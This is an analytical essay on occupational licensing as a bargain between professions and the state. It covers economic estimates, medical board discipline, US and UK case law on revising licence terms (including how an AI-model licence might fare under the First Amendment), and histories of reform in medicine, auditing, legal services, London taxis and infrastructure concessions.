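Better work can still be a bad deal if it costs too much. Suppose 1,000 households a year each pay a plumber $100 to repair a boiler, and plumbers botch 5 per cent of the jobs. The state then requires a licence. The extra training cuts botched jobs to 1 per cent, and the price rises to $120.

A household that hires a licensed plumber pays $20 more and lowers its risk of a botched job by 4 percentage points. It gains only if a botched job costs more than $500, since 4 per cent of $500 is $20. If a botched job means paying $200 for another visit, the lower risk is worth $8 and the household loses $12. If it means $2,000 of flood damage, the lower risk is worth $80 and the household gains $60.

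Now suppose that the damage is $2,000, and that the licence also drives some plumbers out of the trade. 100 remote households can't find a plumber, so they repair their boilers themselves and botch 20 per cent of the jobs. Each used to pay $100 and face $100 of expected damage. Each now pays nothing but faces $400 of expected damage, so it is $200 worse off. The other 900 households gain $54,000 in total and these 100 lose $20,000, so the public is $34,000 better off. If 300 households can't find a plumber, the gain shrinks to $42,000 and the loss grows to $60,000. The public is then $18,000 worse off, even though licensed plumbers do better work than plumbers did before.

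A survey of plumbers' customers would miss this loss, because the 300 households are no longer customers. Anderson and colleagues avoided this problem by counting every maternal death in a state, whether or not a midwife was present. If licensing had left many women to give birth alone, any deaths among them would have counted against licensing.

Kleiner and Soltas tried to make this calculation for real occupations that some American states license and others do not, such as dental assisting, which is licensed in Minnesota but not in neighbouring Wisconsin. Using a national survey of workers that has included questions about licences since 2015, they compared states where a larger share of an occupation's workers had licences with states where a smaller share did. They estimated that licensing an occupation raises wages by 15 per cent and reduces the number of people working in it by 29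 per cent. Customers value the licensed service more, but the extra value offsets only about 80 per cent of the price increase. Overall, licensing reduces the benefit that workers and customers get from the occupation by about 12 per cent.

Workers bear about 70 per cent of that loss because higher wages make up for only about 60 per cent of the burden of the required training, which is mostly time. Licensing can still enrich workers already in the occupation if the law exempts them from the new training, because they get the higher wages without having to do it. Kleiner and Soltas point out that this fits with the support existing workers often give to licensing. It also fits Larson's account rather well.

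Kleiner and Soltas infer the value of quality from what customers spend, so they have to assume that customers understand what they are buying and that nobody else is affected. If a badly installed boiler floods the flat downstairs, the neighbour's loss doesn't appear in the calculation. The main estimates also exclude doctors and lawyers, because every state licenses them and there is no unlicensed state for comparison. They found that customers value a licence more in occupations that more states license. Extending this pattern to occupations that every state licenses, they estimate that licensing makes customers willing to pay 50 per cent more, enough to make licensing worthwhile. This is only weak evidence for medical licensing, because it is projected from occupations such as dental assistants and electricians, whose work differs from surgery.

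### Whether professions police themselves

The professional bargain also includes self-policing, which none of these studies tests. Early twentieth-century midwives did not police themselves. State boards of medical examiners and health officials decided who could practise, and the laws limited what licensed midwives could do. The best evidence that licensing saves lives therefore comes from an occupation that had almost no autonomy.

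Disciplinary records are more relevant. Oshel and Steinbrook (2024), in *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, counted how often American medical boards took serious action, meaning a step that clearly affected a doctor's ability to practise, such as suspending or revoking a licence. They wrote for Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that wants tougher boards, but their figures come from a federal data bank that boards must report to. The boards took 0.81 serious actions per 1,000 doctors a year in 2021-2023, down from 0.92 in 2019-2021. Ohio's rate was 1.82 and neighbouring Indiana's was 0.17.

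Oshel and Steinbrook attribute all such differences to the boards, arguing that doctors are no worse in one state than in another. This probably goes too far, since patients in some states may complain more and the pandemic may have disrupted some boards more than others. Still, it is hard to believe that doctors in Ohio are eleven times as likely to deserve serious discipline as doctors in Indiana. Either Ohio's board is too harsh or Indiana's is too lenient, and perhaps both.

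The figures can't show what the right rate would be. Oshel and Steinbrook cite a federal study which found that 13.5 per cent of older and disabled Americans in hospital in October 2008 suffered some harm from their care, and that 44 per cent of these cases were preventable. Fewer than one serious action per 1,000 doctors looks very low by comparison, but many preventable injuries come from a delay or an honest mistake, and few people would want a doctor to lose her licence for one of those.

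*The Licensing Racket*, by the law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth, suggests why boards might be lenient. It draws on visits to board meetings and hundreds of hours of interviews with board members and applicants. She concludes that boards protect insiders from competition and overlook unethical behaviour, and that even boards willing to discipline people lack the resources to investigate them. She reports that the United States has more than 1,500 licensing boards, made up mostly of volunteers from the occupations they regulate. A volunteer with a practice to run has limited time to investigate a colleague, and may not want to. Her research helps explain how boards fail, but it is weaker evidence of how often they fail.

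### What a defender of the bargain can still claim

A defender of licensing can fairly claim that the law should sometimes keep untrained people away from dangerous work. The case is strongest when mistakes do serious harm and clients can't learn from experience who is safe. The required training should also address a known cause of that harm and be cheap enough that it doesn't leave people without help. Midwife licensing met these conditions reasonably well. Much of medicine probably meets the first two conditions, and so does some legal work, such as defending a person accused of murder. It is much less clear that a decade of training is the cheapest way to make a doctor safe.

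Exclusive rights are harder to defend when they cover tasks that other trained people could do. Anderson and colleagues cite research on American rules that require doctors to supervise nurse midwives, which found no evidence that the rules affect birth weight or injuries to babies. They also cite other research on laws that stop nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, from prescribing certain drugs. These laws had no apparent effect on infant deaths, but children's check-ups cost more where they applied. Infant deaths are a crude measure of good prescribing, so the laws may have had benefits that the researchers missed. But doctors receive the exclusive right and the public pays for it, so doctors should have to show what those benefits are.

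Defenders of self-policing have much less evidence, and Indiana's record makes it hard to claim that the profession as a whole disciplines its members well.

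## Whether the state can be bound by such a bargain

A legislature might look at a disciplinary record like Indiana's and decide that doctors have not kept their side of the bargain. It might then move discipline to a government agency, or let nurses do work that the law now reserves for doctors. If the professional bargain were a legal contract, doctors could ask a court to stop the change or make the state pay for it. American doctors could cite the Constitution, which forbids any state to pass a law "impairing the Obligation of Contracts". In 1819, in a case about Dartmouth College, the Supreme Court held that a corporation's charter from the state can be such a contract.

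A medical licence is a little like a charter, since the state grants a privilege and the holder spends years and a good deal of money relying on it. But over the following decades the Court greatly narrowed what holders of such grants could claim.

### The bridge and the lottery

In 1785 Massachusetts chartered a company to build a toll bridge between Boston and Charlestown, and it later extended the company's right to collect tolls to seventy years. The bridge was very profitable. In 1828, with decades of the charter left to run, the legislature chartered a second bridge close by, which was to become free once its builders had recovered their costs. The old company kept its charter, but the prospect of a free crossing nearby left the charter worth very little, and the company sued.

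The charter did not say that the company's right was exclusive. The company argued that exclusivity was implied, because nobody would build a bridge in return for tolls that the state was free to destroy. In *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge* (1837), Justice Joseph Story agreed in dissent. Chief Justice Roger Taney held that courts must read public grants narrowly, and that a state gives up only what the grant plainly says. He was partly concerned about railways, a new technology that was taking traffic from turnpike companies with similar charters. If every charter implied protection from competition, Taney feared, those companies would demand payment before anyone could lay a track.

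Dermatologists would be in much the same position as the bridge company if a legislature allowed a free phone tool to diagnose skin cancer. No statute promises that this work will always be theirs, however long they trained. Story's worry still has some force, because people who expect the state to allow such competition will invest less or ask for more in return, though under Taney's rule they can still ask for a written promise.

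Even a written promise may not bind the state. In 1867 Mississippi chartered a company to run a lottery for 25 years, in return for $5,000 up front and annual payments. By 1870 a new state constitution had banned lotteries and the legislature had made it an offence to run one. The charter's wording was clear, but in *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880) the Court unanimously upheld the ban. "No legislature can bargain away the public health or the public morals," wrote Chief Justice Morrison Waite. The company had bought only a suspension of the state's ordinary powers, which the state could end at any time. Waite's reasoning applies even more strongly to doctors, since he names public health first. Under it, a state would have no power to promise doctors permanent control of medical licensing.

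### What a licence holder can demand

Frank Dent had practised medicine in West Virginia since 1876. A few years later, the state required every doctor to hold a diploma from a reputable medical college, have practised in the state for ten years, or pass an examination. Dent's diploma came from a Cincinnati college that the state board of health did not consider reputable. He kept practising, and a court fined him.

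The Supreme Court unanimously upheld Dent's conviction in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). Justice Stephen Field gave the familiar reason that few patients can judge a doctor's learning for themselves. He also thought it obvious that a state could require practising doctors to keep up with their profession's new discoveries. The state could therefore change the terms for people who had entered the profession under the old ones. But Field thought the right to practise had value, and a state could not take it away arbitrarily. Its requirements had to be relevant to the work and within reach of someone who studied reasonably hard.

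Later cases gave licence holders more procedural protection. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, discuss two that matter for any licensing scheme. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia suspended the licences of uninsured drivers involved in accidents unless they put up money to cover possible claims. The Court held that the state first had to give a driver a hearing on whether he might reasonably be found at fault. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a university let a lecturer's one-year contract run out without giving a reason. The Court held that he had no right to a hearing because he had no legitimate claim to a second year. Someone whose permission continues unless the state finds fault is therefore better protected than someone whose permission expires after a fixed term.

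This protection applies to decisions about individuals. When a state changes a rule for everyone, the people affected generally have no constitutional right to be heard one by one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the reason in a 1915 case about property taxes in Denver, writing that a rule may affect so many people that they have to protect themselves through politics. A medical board must hear a dermatologist before it revokes her licence for misconduct, but the legislature need not hear her before ending every dermatologist's exclusive right to diagnose moles.

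### When the government has to pay

Courts sometimes enforce governments' promises. In the 1980s, hundreds of American savings institutions, known as thrifts, were failing, and the federal fund that insured their deposits was running out of money. Regulators persuaded healthier thrifts to take over failing ones by offering them favourable accounting. A buyer could treat the amount by which the failing thrift's debts exceeded its assets as an asset called goodwill, and count it towards its required capital.

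Suppose a thrift with $150 million of capital takes over one whose debts exceed its assets by $100 million. Its real capital is now $50 million. If the rules require $90 million, it meets the requirement only as long as it can count the $100 million shortfall as goodwill. In 1989 Congress sharply restricted this practice, and thrifts that had relied on it suddenly had too little capital. Regulators seized two of the three thrifts whose cases reached the Supreme Court.

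In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Court held 7–2 that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. Justice David Souter's leading opinion depended on what the regulators had promised. If they had promised that Congress would never change the capital rules, they would have been trying to sell a power of government, as Mississippi had. Souter read the contracts as a promise to bear the cost if the rules changed, much as an insurer promises to pay after a fire without promising to prevent one. Congress could still tighten the rules, but the government had to compensate the thrifts. One of them, Glendale Federal, eventually won about $380 million.

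The thrifts had negotiated with particular officials over particular sums, and they had documents to show the court. Doctors as a profession have nothing similar. An individual surgeon might have a five-year salary agreement with a state hospital, but it would cover her pay, not the profession's control over surgery.

### The regulatory compact

Public utilities are a harder case because the exchange is more explicit than in medicine but often isn't set out in any single document. Lawyers and economists call this exchange the regulatory compact. An electricity company gets an exclusive territory, and in return it must serve everyone who lives there at prices set by a public commission. The commission is supposed to set prices high enough to cover the company's prudent costs and give its investors a fair return.

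The dispute begins when the state lets competitors in. Suppose a company builds a power station for $1 billion, with the commission's approval, and expects to recover the cost from customers in equal parts over forty years. After ten years it has recovered $250 million and has $750 million left to recover. The state then allows customers to buy power elsewhere, prices fall, and the station's future earnings are worth $300 million. Somebody must bear the remaining $450 million, which is called a stranded cost.

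J. Gregory Sidak and Daniel Spulber argued in *Deregulatory Takings and the Regulatory Contract* (1997) that the state should compensate the company. The company had a legal duty to serve its territory, and it accepted limits on its profits in good years because it expected to recover its costs in bad ones. Herbert Hovenkamp, a scholar of competition law, was among those who disagreed. Opponents could cite *Charles River Bridge*, since the state had seldom explicitly promised to keep competitors out. They could also argue that customers had already paid investors to take this risk. If the commission allowed a return of 10 per cent when government bonds paid 6, some of the difference presumably compensated investors for possible losses.

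The Supreme Court has given utilities some protection, but less than Sidak and Spulber wanted. Regulators may not set prices so low that they confiscate a company's property. But in a 1945 case about a San Francisco streetcar company that was losing passengers, the Court held that regulators need not rescue a business from economic decline. In 1989 it allowed Pennsylvania to stop utilities from charging customers for cancelled nuclear plants, because the companies' overall returns were still adequate. When American states opened their electricity markets in the 1990s, many let utilities recover much of their stranded cost through a charge on customers' bills, though no Supreme Court decision had required this. Legislators wanted the utilities' cooperation, and probably also wanted to avoid a court ruling on the question.

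The professions' claim is weaker than the utilities'. A dermatologist in private practice can usually turn new patients away, and no commission caps her profits in good years. She has given up less, so she has less reason to expect the state to make up her losses.

### Boards run by the people they license

A profession might argue that the state has at least handed over the power to regulate, and that courts should respect however the profession uses it. North Carolina's dentists made a version of this argument. Six of the eight members of the state's dental board were practising dentists, chosen by other dentists. When beauty salons and shopping-mall kiosks began to whiten teeth more cheaply, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, many of them warning that unlicensed dentistry is a crime, and the cheaper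 providers largely left the state.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, accused North Carolina's dental board of illegally restraining trade. The board replied that it was part of the state, and American competition law generally leaves states free to restrict competition. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected this defence six to three. If people active in an occupation control the board that regulates it, the board is immune only when the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must have no stake in the market, review the substance of the board's decisions and be able to overturn them. Justice Samuel Alito objected that the board should be immune because North Carolina had created it as a state agency.

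The ruling still allows states to appoint dentists to dental boards. But it means a profession cannot restrict competition as it sees fit just because the state has given it the power to regulate itself. The same reasoning would apply to a state board on which AI developers decided whether a new rival could release its model.

### Permission, promise and understanding

A dermatologist's licence is a permission that the state can revoke. She is entitled to a fair hearing before she loses it and to requirements that relate to dermatology, but normally not to compensation if the state lets other people do her work. The thrifts in *Winstar* had an enforceable promise, which is much rarer. An official with the authority to make such a promise must do so in clear terms, and it is safest when it concerns money and leaves the legislature free to act.

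The professional bargain is usually a political understanding rather than either of these. Legislators leave the medical profession to judge its own members because they think this works well, or because doctors would resist any other arrangement. If legislators change the arrangement, doctors can lobby, refuse to cooperate or campaign against the government, but they can rarely win damages. Such an understanding can still last for a century if both sides need each other. It can also exist alongside real contracts. The Pentagon had a contract with Anthropic before their dispute, for example, but an agreement to buy software would not normally limit how the government may later regulate it.

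The result is similar in Britain, where Parliament can make or repeal any law and no Parliament can bind a later one. Parliament could therefore close the medical register, whatever ministers told doctors in the 1940s, and no court could strike the act down. British courts sometimes hold public bodies to their promises. In 1999 the Court of Appeal stopped a health authority from closing the home where it had promised Pamela Coughlan, a severely disabled woman, that she could live for the rest of her life. But this protection applies only against officials, and Parliament can remove it.

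### What a state may not ask for in return

American states can change the terms of a licence, but the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits those terms. This matters most for professionals who work mainly by talking. A 2019 Colorado law forbade licensed counsellors to try to change the sexual orientation or gender identity of anyone under 18, on pain of a fine, probation or the loss of their licence. It allowed them to offer acceptance and support, and to help someone through a gender transition. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado who uses no drugs or physical methods, challenged the law only as it applied to conversation.

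The lower courts treated the law as a regulation of professional conduct, so they asked only whether it was a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that this test was too weak. As applied to Chiles, the law let her express one view to a client and punished her for expressing the opposite one. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts and left the ban on physical methods alone, but the ban on talk seems unlikely to survive. The legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky writes in *Conversion therapy and professional speech* (2026) that the Court essentially declared that ban unconstitutional.

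Colorado conceded that an unlicensed life coach could lawfully give the advice it had forbidden Chiles to give. If a licence is a bargain, the difference makes sense, because she accepted stricter rules in return for the benefits of being licensed. The majority did not think a licence could have this effect. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with qualifications, and that a state's interest in these gives it no automatic right to dictate a professional's point of view.

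In dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson replied that states have long regulated how doctors practise as well as who may practise. She pointed out that any standard of care favours some views over others. Nobody objects, for example, if a state forbids a dietician to tell an anorexic patient to eat less but allows the opposite advice. Gorsuch answered that the professional consensus can be wrong. In the 1950s American psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a disorder, and on Jackson's reasoning a state could have forbidden counsellors to tell gay clients that nothing was wrong with them. Jackson thought the legislature could change the law when the evidence changed, which is true but would not have helped those clients in the meantime.

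Both have a point, but the majority does not fully explain what a state should do about the dietician. A malpractice suit is possible, but only after the patient has been harmed. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the result but wrote that a law that restricted a subject without taking sides would raise a harder question. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026), the ruling could make it much harder for states to defend other laws on medical practice. A commentator in Bloomberg Law's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* asks whether lawyers are now freer to coach witnesses. That seems unlikely, since the majority exempted speech closely tied to a separate crime, and coaching a witness to lie is a crime.

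### Licensing a model that produces text

A licence to release an AI model raises the same problem, because language models mostly produce text. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this text, or the software behind it, is protected speech. Mark and Scher, who work on AI safety and wrote before *Chiles*, expect courts to treat the output as the speech of the person using the model. They also expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with one another. They don't expect protection for a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its responses, because people don't use weights to communicate ideas.

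If the First Amendment does apply, a licence is a prior restraint, because the developer needs permission before anyone speaks. Courts are suspicious of prior restraints, but they allow some licensing schemes. Mark and Scher say a scheme should have four safeguards: clear standards for approval, prompt decisions, a right for refused applicants to go to court, and a requirement that the government justify its refusal there.

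The terms of the licence matter too. A requirement to protect the weights from thieves should be easy to defend, because it doesn't regulate what the model writes. It is harder to defend a requirement that the model refuse to explain how to make a biological weapon, which depends on the content of the text. Mark and Scher suggest that such a requirement is closer to banning conduct than banning speech. That argument looks weaker after *Chiles*, since the majority would not let Colorado turn speech into conduct by calling it treatment.

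The government would then probably have to show that the requirement was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A rule about biological weapons might well pass this demanding test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court applied a demanding test to a ban on giving terrorist groups expert training, even in settling disputes peacefully, and upheld it. Kagan's opinion would also help the government, because a refusal to give weapon instructions does not favour one side of a public debate. A requirement that chatbots affirm a teenager's gender identity and never question it would be much closer to Colorado's law, and would probably fail.

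Developers would also have procedural rights. Mark and Scher advise legislators to state exactly when a developer becomes entitled to a licence, and to make licences expire unless the developer renews them, because an indefinite licence would create an indefinite entitlement. A regulator would usually have to hold a hearing before revoking a licence early. In an emergency it could probably act first and hold the hearing afterwards, as a court allowed Chicago to do with spoiled food in 1908.

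A developer that had spent heavily on a model before the government blocked its release might still claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires payment when the government takes private property. Its claim would be stronger if officials had agreed in writing to cover such losses, as they had with the thrifts. If the licence had warned from the start that its conditions could change, the developer would find it harder to argue that it had relied on the old ones.

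## How the terms have been revised in the past

Courts seldom stop a state from changing the terms on which a profession works, but legislatures have often left those terms unchanged for decades. Some changes have happened without any new law. The changes can usefully be sorted by whose agreement each one needed.

### Four kinds of change

A renegotiation needs both sides to agree. On 1 July 1962, the day Saskatchewan's public medical insurance began, most of the province's doctors stopped all but emergency work. After about three weeks, they signed an agreement with the government. The province kept universal insurance, the doctors kept fee-for-service payment and the right to practise outside the plan, and the legislature amended its act to reflect the agreement.

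The state can impose a change without the profession's agreement. American bar associations banned lawyers from advertising until 1977, when the Supreme Court ruled in favor of two Arizona lawyers who had advertised their prices for simple divorces. The State Bar of Arizona had defended the ban.

A profession can also reinterpret its duties while the law stays the same. In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken found that about 90 per cent of the doctors he surveyed in Chicago preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. When Dennis Novack and colleagues repeated the survey at another American hospital in the late 1970s, 97 per cent preferred to tell them. Cruess and Cruess, following Daniels, describe the wider move away from paternalism as a negotiation that took place in many separate places over many decades. Patients campaigning for their rights and courts starting to require fuller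 disclosure contributed to the change, but no legislature ordered it.

The terms can erode without anyone agreeing to change them. When competitors win a profession's customers, its privileges lose value even though the law still grants them. In an early example, wealthier American women switched from midwives to doctors.

Many changes are a mixture. Legislators may have included a concession in a statute because they needed the profession's support, or only because they wanted less trouble. To tell which, one has to find out whether the profession could have blocked the change.

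### British medicine from 1858 to 2012

Doctors ran the General Medical Council from its creation in 1858. For more than a century it mostly punished doctors for offences such as advertising or sleeping with patients. Until 1997 it had little power over a doctor who was simply bad at the job.

Doctors won the first big revision. In 1970 Britain's General Medical Council began to charge them an annual fee, and thousands refused to pay, complaining that they had too little say in how the council was run. The government set up an inquiry under Alec Merrison, a physicist. His 1975 report described regulation as a contract between the public and the profession. In 1978 Parliament gave elected doctors a majority on the council and gave the council powers over doctors too ill to practise safely. The revision was a renegotiation, because the council could hardly have kept a register that thousands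 of doctors refused to pay for.

The next revision began with the deaths of babies at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. In 1990 Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, began to warn colleagues that too many babies were dying after heart surgery. The operations continued until 1995, when eighteen-month-old Joshua Loveday died after an operation that several colleagues had wanted to postpone. In 1998 the GMC found three doctors guilty of serious professional misconduct, and the government opened a public inquiry under Ian Kennedy, a lawyer. He reported in 2001 that between 1991 and 1995 some 30 to 35 more babies had died at Bristol than one would expect at a typical unit. The following year Parliament created the body that is now the Professional Standards Authority, which could ask a court to overturn disciplinary decisions that were too lenient.

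In February 1999 the General Medical Council (GMC) decided that doctors should regularly have to show that they were still fit to practise. It called this revalidation and planned to start in April 2005. In January 2000 a jury convicted Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, of murdering fifteen patients. An inquiry led by the judge Janet Smith later found that he had killed at least 215. The GMC had known since 1976 that he had obtained drugs by deception to feed an addiction, and had let him carry on practising.

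Smith reported on the GMC in December 2004. She thought it had been too protective of doctors, and that its version of revalidation would not properly test them because it relied on appraisals that almost no doctor could fail. The GMC postponed the scheme. The government published its own plans in 2007, Parliament legislated in 2008, and revalidation began on 3 December 2012, nearly fourteen years after the GMC had agreed to it. General-purpose language models have existed for less time than that. Doctors now have an appraisal every year, using evidence that includes feedback from patients and colleagues. Every five years a senior doctor recommends to the GMC whether each of them should keep their licence.

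Doctors gave up their elected majority on the General Medical Council (GMC) and a licence that had lasted until they retired or did something seriously wrong. The GMC had to accept a lower standard of proof in misconduct cases, under which a panel need only find an allegation more likely than not. The government dropped its plan to move disciplinary hearings to a separate body, which Parliament had created in 2008 but ministers abolished before it heard a case. The GMC kept the hearings under a tribunal service with some independence. Doctors still make most of the judgements in revalidation, the periodic renewal of their licences. The government could have imposed all these changes without doctors' agreement, but it needed thousands of them to carry out the appraisals.

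Revalidation would probably not have caught Shipman, whose patients mostly liked him. Independent checks on the deaths he certified would have had a much better chance. Smith proposed such checks in 2003, but they became compulsory throughout England and Wales only in September 2024.

### American auditing after Enron

Congress acted much faster on auditors. Until 2002, American accounting firms reviewed one another's audits under a Public Oversight Board. The board had no legal powers and got most of its money from the profession, according to *Auditing the Auditors*, a history of the reforms by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Historical Society. In 2000 the chairman of the SEC, which regulates American stock markets, tried to limit the consulting that firms could sell to companies they audited, but Congress rebuffed him.

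Enron, the country's seventh largest company, went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after announcing a large correction to its past earnings. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from Enron for consulting and other services than for auditing. On 17 January 2002 a new SEC chairman, Harvey Pitt, proposed a private oversight body on terms close to the profession's own. He hadn't consulted the Public Oversight Board, and all five members resigned within a week. In March the Justice Department indicted Andersen for shredding documents, and the firm collapsed within months.

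In April the House of Representatives passed a mild bill, which the accounting profession supported, by 334 votes to 90. Senator Paul Sarbanes had a stronger bill, but his staff had to cancel a committee vote on it in May because they didn't have enough votes. Mike Enzi, the only accountant in the Senate, carried proposals back and forth between Sarbanes and the firms, and on the night of 17 June he agreed to support Sarbanes's bill in return for some changes. The committee approved it the next day, but the Senate had no time for a full debate before September.

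On 25 June 2002 WorldCom, a telephone company, announced that it had overstated its earnings by more than $3.8 billion. When an aide to Michael Oxley, the sponsor of the House bill, heard the news, he thought, "We've lost our leverage." The Senate passed the Sarbanes bill 97–0 in July, and President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July. The new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) opened in January 2003 with four members and four staff. American firms that audited listed companies had to register with it by 22 October 2003, according to PCAOB's *The First 500 Days*.

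Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the accounting profession's main association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), lost the power to set standards for audits of listed companies, which it had held since the 1930s (Pallais, *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*). Firms could no longer sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audited. In return, Congress gave firms some secrecy. Parts of the new oversight board's inspection reports stay confidential, and so do disciplinary cases until the firm has used up its appeals to the SEC. This gives a firm a reason to fight a case for years even when its defense is weak, because investors won't hear of the charge in the meantime. The act also brought auditors new work, since many companies now had to pay them to check their internal financial controls.

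Enzi's changes were negotiated, but Congress imposed the main reform. The profession had backed a different bill and could not stop the one that passed. In December 2002, more than four months after the act became law, the AICPA's chairman wrote that accountants intended to be "full partners" in change, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Our History*.

The statute came only eight months after the bankruptcy, but committees and expert panels had already worked out most of the ideas that Sarbanes used. The SEC Historical Society traces the demand for independent oversight back more than thirty years, to a series of failures that began in 1965 with Westec, a Houston oil and mining company.

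### The audit board since 2025

Lawmakers have recently tried to reverse some of these revisions. In May 2025 the House voted 215–214 for a budget bill that would have defunded the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that this was a change of policy and would need 60 votes, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*. The AICPA supported "healthy oversight" of auditors, whichever agency provided it.

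The PCAOB survived, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget and standards. In January 2026 the SEC appointed four new members to the five-member board, including Demetrios Logothetis, a retired Ernst & Young partner, as chairman (Thomson Reuters, *SEC Chairman Atkins expects new PCAOB members to bring board back*, 2026). The board's budget fell by 9.4 per cent to $362.1 million in 2026. A further cut still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). In August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

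In September the PCAOB (2026) also dropped a requirement for an outsider's check on firms' quality control before it took effect. The SEC approved the change in November (Bramwell, 2026, in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). One argument for dropping the check, reported in Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*, was that reviewers would want to please the firms that chose and paid them. That is a fair point, but it applies equally to auditors, whom the audited companies choose and pay.

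The SEC may also narrow what auditors must check. In May 2026 it proposed exempting all but the largest listed companies from the audit of internal controls. It estimates that the exempt group would include about 81 per cent of reporting companies, which account for only about 6.5 per cent of the value of publicly traded shares (Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*).

The board still registers, inspects and disciplines firms, and in November it reorganised its enforcement staff into five specialised units (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*). The board says its changes will cut costs without weakening investor protection, and it is too early to know whether audits will get worse. Congress tightened the rules only after a scandal, and regulators have since been able to loosen them with little public attention.

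### Legal services in England

The reform of English legal services resulted from accumulated criticism rather than a single scandal. In 2001 the Office of Fair Trading, which enforced competition law, criticised several of the legal profession's rules as restrictive. Clients had also complained for years that the Law Society, which both represented and regulated solicitors, was slow to handle complaints. In July 2003 the government asked David Clementi, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to review the whole system.

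Clementi reported in December 2004. He considered giving all regulation to a single new authority, but recommended leaving it with the professional bodies, supervised by a new board, if they separated it from their lobbying. He also thought that lawyers should be able to go into business with non-lawyers, and that outsiders should be able to invest in law firms. While the government was preparing its bill, an official commissioner fined the Law Society £250,000 over its plans for handling complaints, which probably weakened its case for continuing to regulate itself.

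Parliament passed the Legal Services Act in October 2007. The Legal Services Board took up its full powers in January 2010, and an independent ombudsman began to hear complaints that October. The first licence for a firm with non-lawyer owners followed in October 2011. The solicitors' regulator issued its first three such licences in March 2012, almost nine years after Clementi's appointment. One went to the legal arm of the Co-operative Group, known mainly for its supermarkets and funerals, and another to a small firm that wanted to make its practice manager a partner.

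Lawyers gave up exclusive ownership of law firms and the final say over complaints. They kept the tasks that English law reserves to them, such as conducting litigation. The act therefore changed who could profit from legal work much more than who could do it. The government gave up the simpler option of a single regulator and had to consult the country's most senior judge before appointing members of the new board. This was the closest of the three reforms to a renegotiation, though a government with a secure majority could probably have passed most of it against the lawyers' wishes.

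### Scandal, technology and the London taxi

Scandals largely determined when Parliament changed the regulation of doctors and when Congress changed the regulation of auditors. They had less influence on what the changes were, since the GMC had proposed revalidation before Shipman's conviction and reformers had been criticising auditors for decades. In legal services, complaints and competition policy prompted the changes instead.

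Technology played a small part in all three. Joshua Loveday died after an arterial switch, an operation that surgeons had taken up fairly recently and that took practice to do well. A surgeon needed no permission beyond his licence to attempt it. But advances in surgery did not prompt the Bristol inquiry, and Kennedy's main concern was that people who knew about the deaths had failed to stop them.

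London's taxi trade is a clearer case of technology changing the terms. Its black-cab drivers must memorise the streets within six miles of Charing Cross, which usually takes several years. In return, only they may pick up passengers who hail them in the street. Drivers of other hire cars, known as minicabs, must wait for a booking, and the law forbids them to fit a taximeter.

Satellite navigation gave every minicab driver a fairly good substitute for those years of study. Then smartphones made booking a car almost as quick as hailing one. Uber started in London in 2012. Taxi drivers argued that a phone that helped calculate the fare was a taximeter, but in October 2015 the High Court disagreed. The number of licensed minicab drivers rose from about 65,000 in 2013 to more than 110,000 in 2017.

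The terms for taxi drivers changed by erosion. Drivers kept their exclusive right to be hailed, but fewer people wanted to hail them. They still had to learn the streets, charge regulated fares and drive expensive wheelchair-accessible cars. Parliament had not broken a promise to them, but it had also offered them nothing in return for what they had lost. The change took only about five years, partly because it didn't require an inquiry or a statute.

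### Concessions in Latin America

Three professions and a taxi trade are too few cases to show how often terms change. Infrastructure concessions are easier to count because they are written contracts. In a concession, a government gives a company the right to run a water system or a toll road for a fixed period, usually 15 to 30 years. In return, the company invests, meets standards and charges regulated prices.

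The economist J. Luis Guasch collected data on more than 1,000 concessions that governments in Latin America and the Caribbean granted between 1985 and 2000. In *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch, 2004), he counts a contract as renegotiated if the parties significantly changed its terms, such as prices, investment or the length of the concession, in a way it had not provided for. Scheduled price reviews don't count. By this definition, the parties renegotiated 30 per cent of the contracts, or 41.5 per cent excluding telecommunications, where governments mostly sold the companies outright.

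Renegotiations usually came very early, on average 2.2 years after the concession was awarded, and 85 per cent came within four years. The company alone requested 61 per cent of them, the government alone 26 per cent, and both together 13 per cent. Renegotiation rates varied widely between kinds of concession.

| Concessions | Share renegotiated |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 9.7% |
| Transport | 54.7% |
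| Water and sanitation | 74.4% |
| With a regulatory agency in place | 17% |
| Without a regulatory agency | 61% |
| Awarded by competitive bidding (excluding telecommunications) | 46% |
| Awarded by direct negotiation (excluding telecommunications) | 8% |

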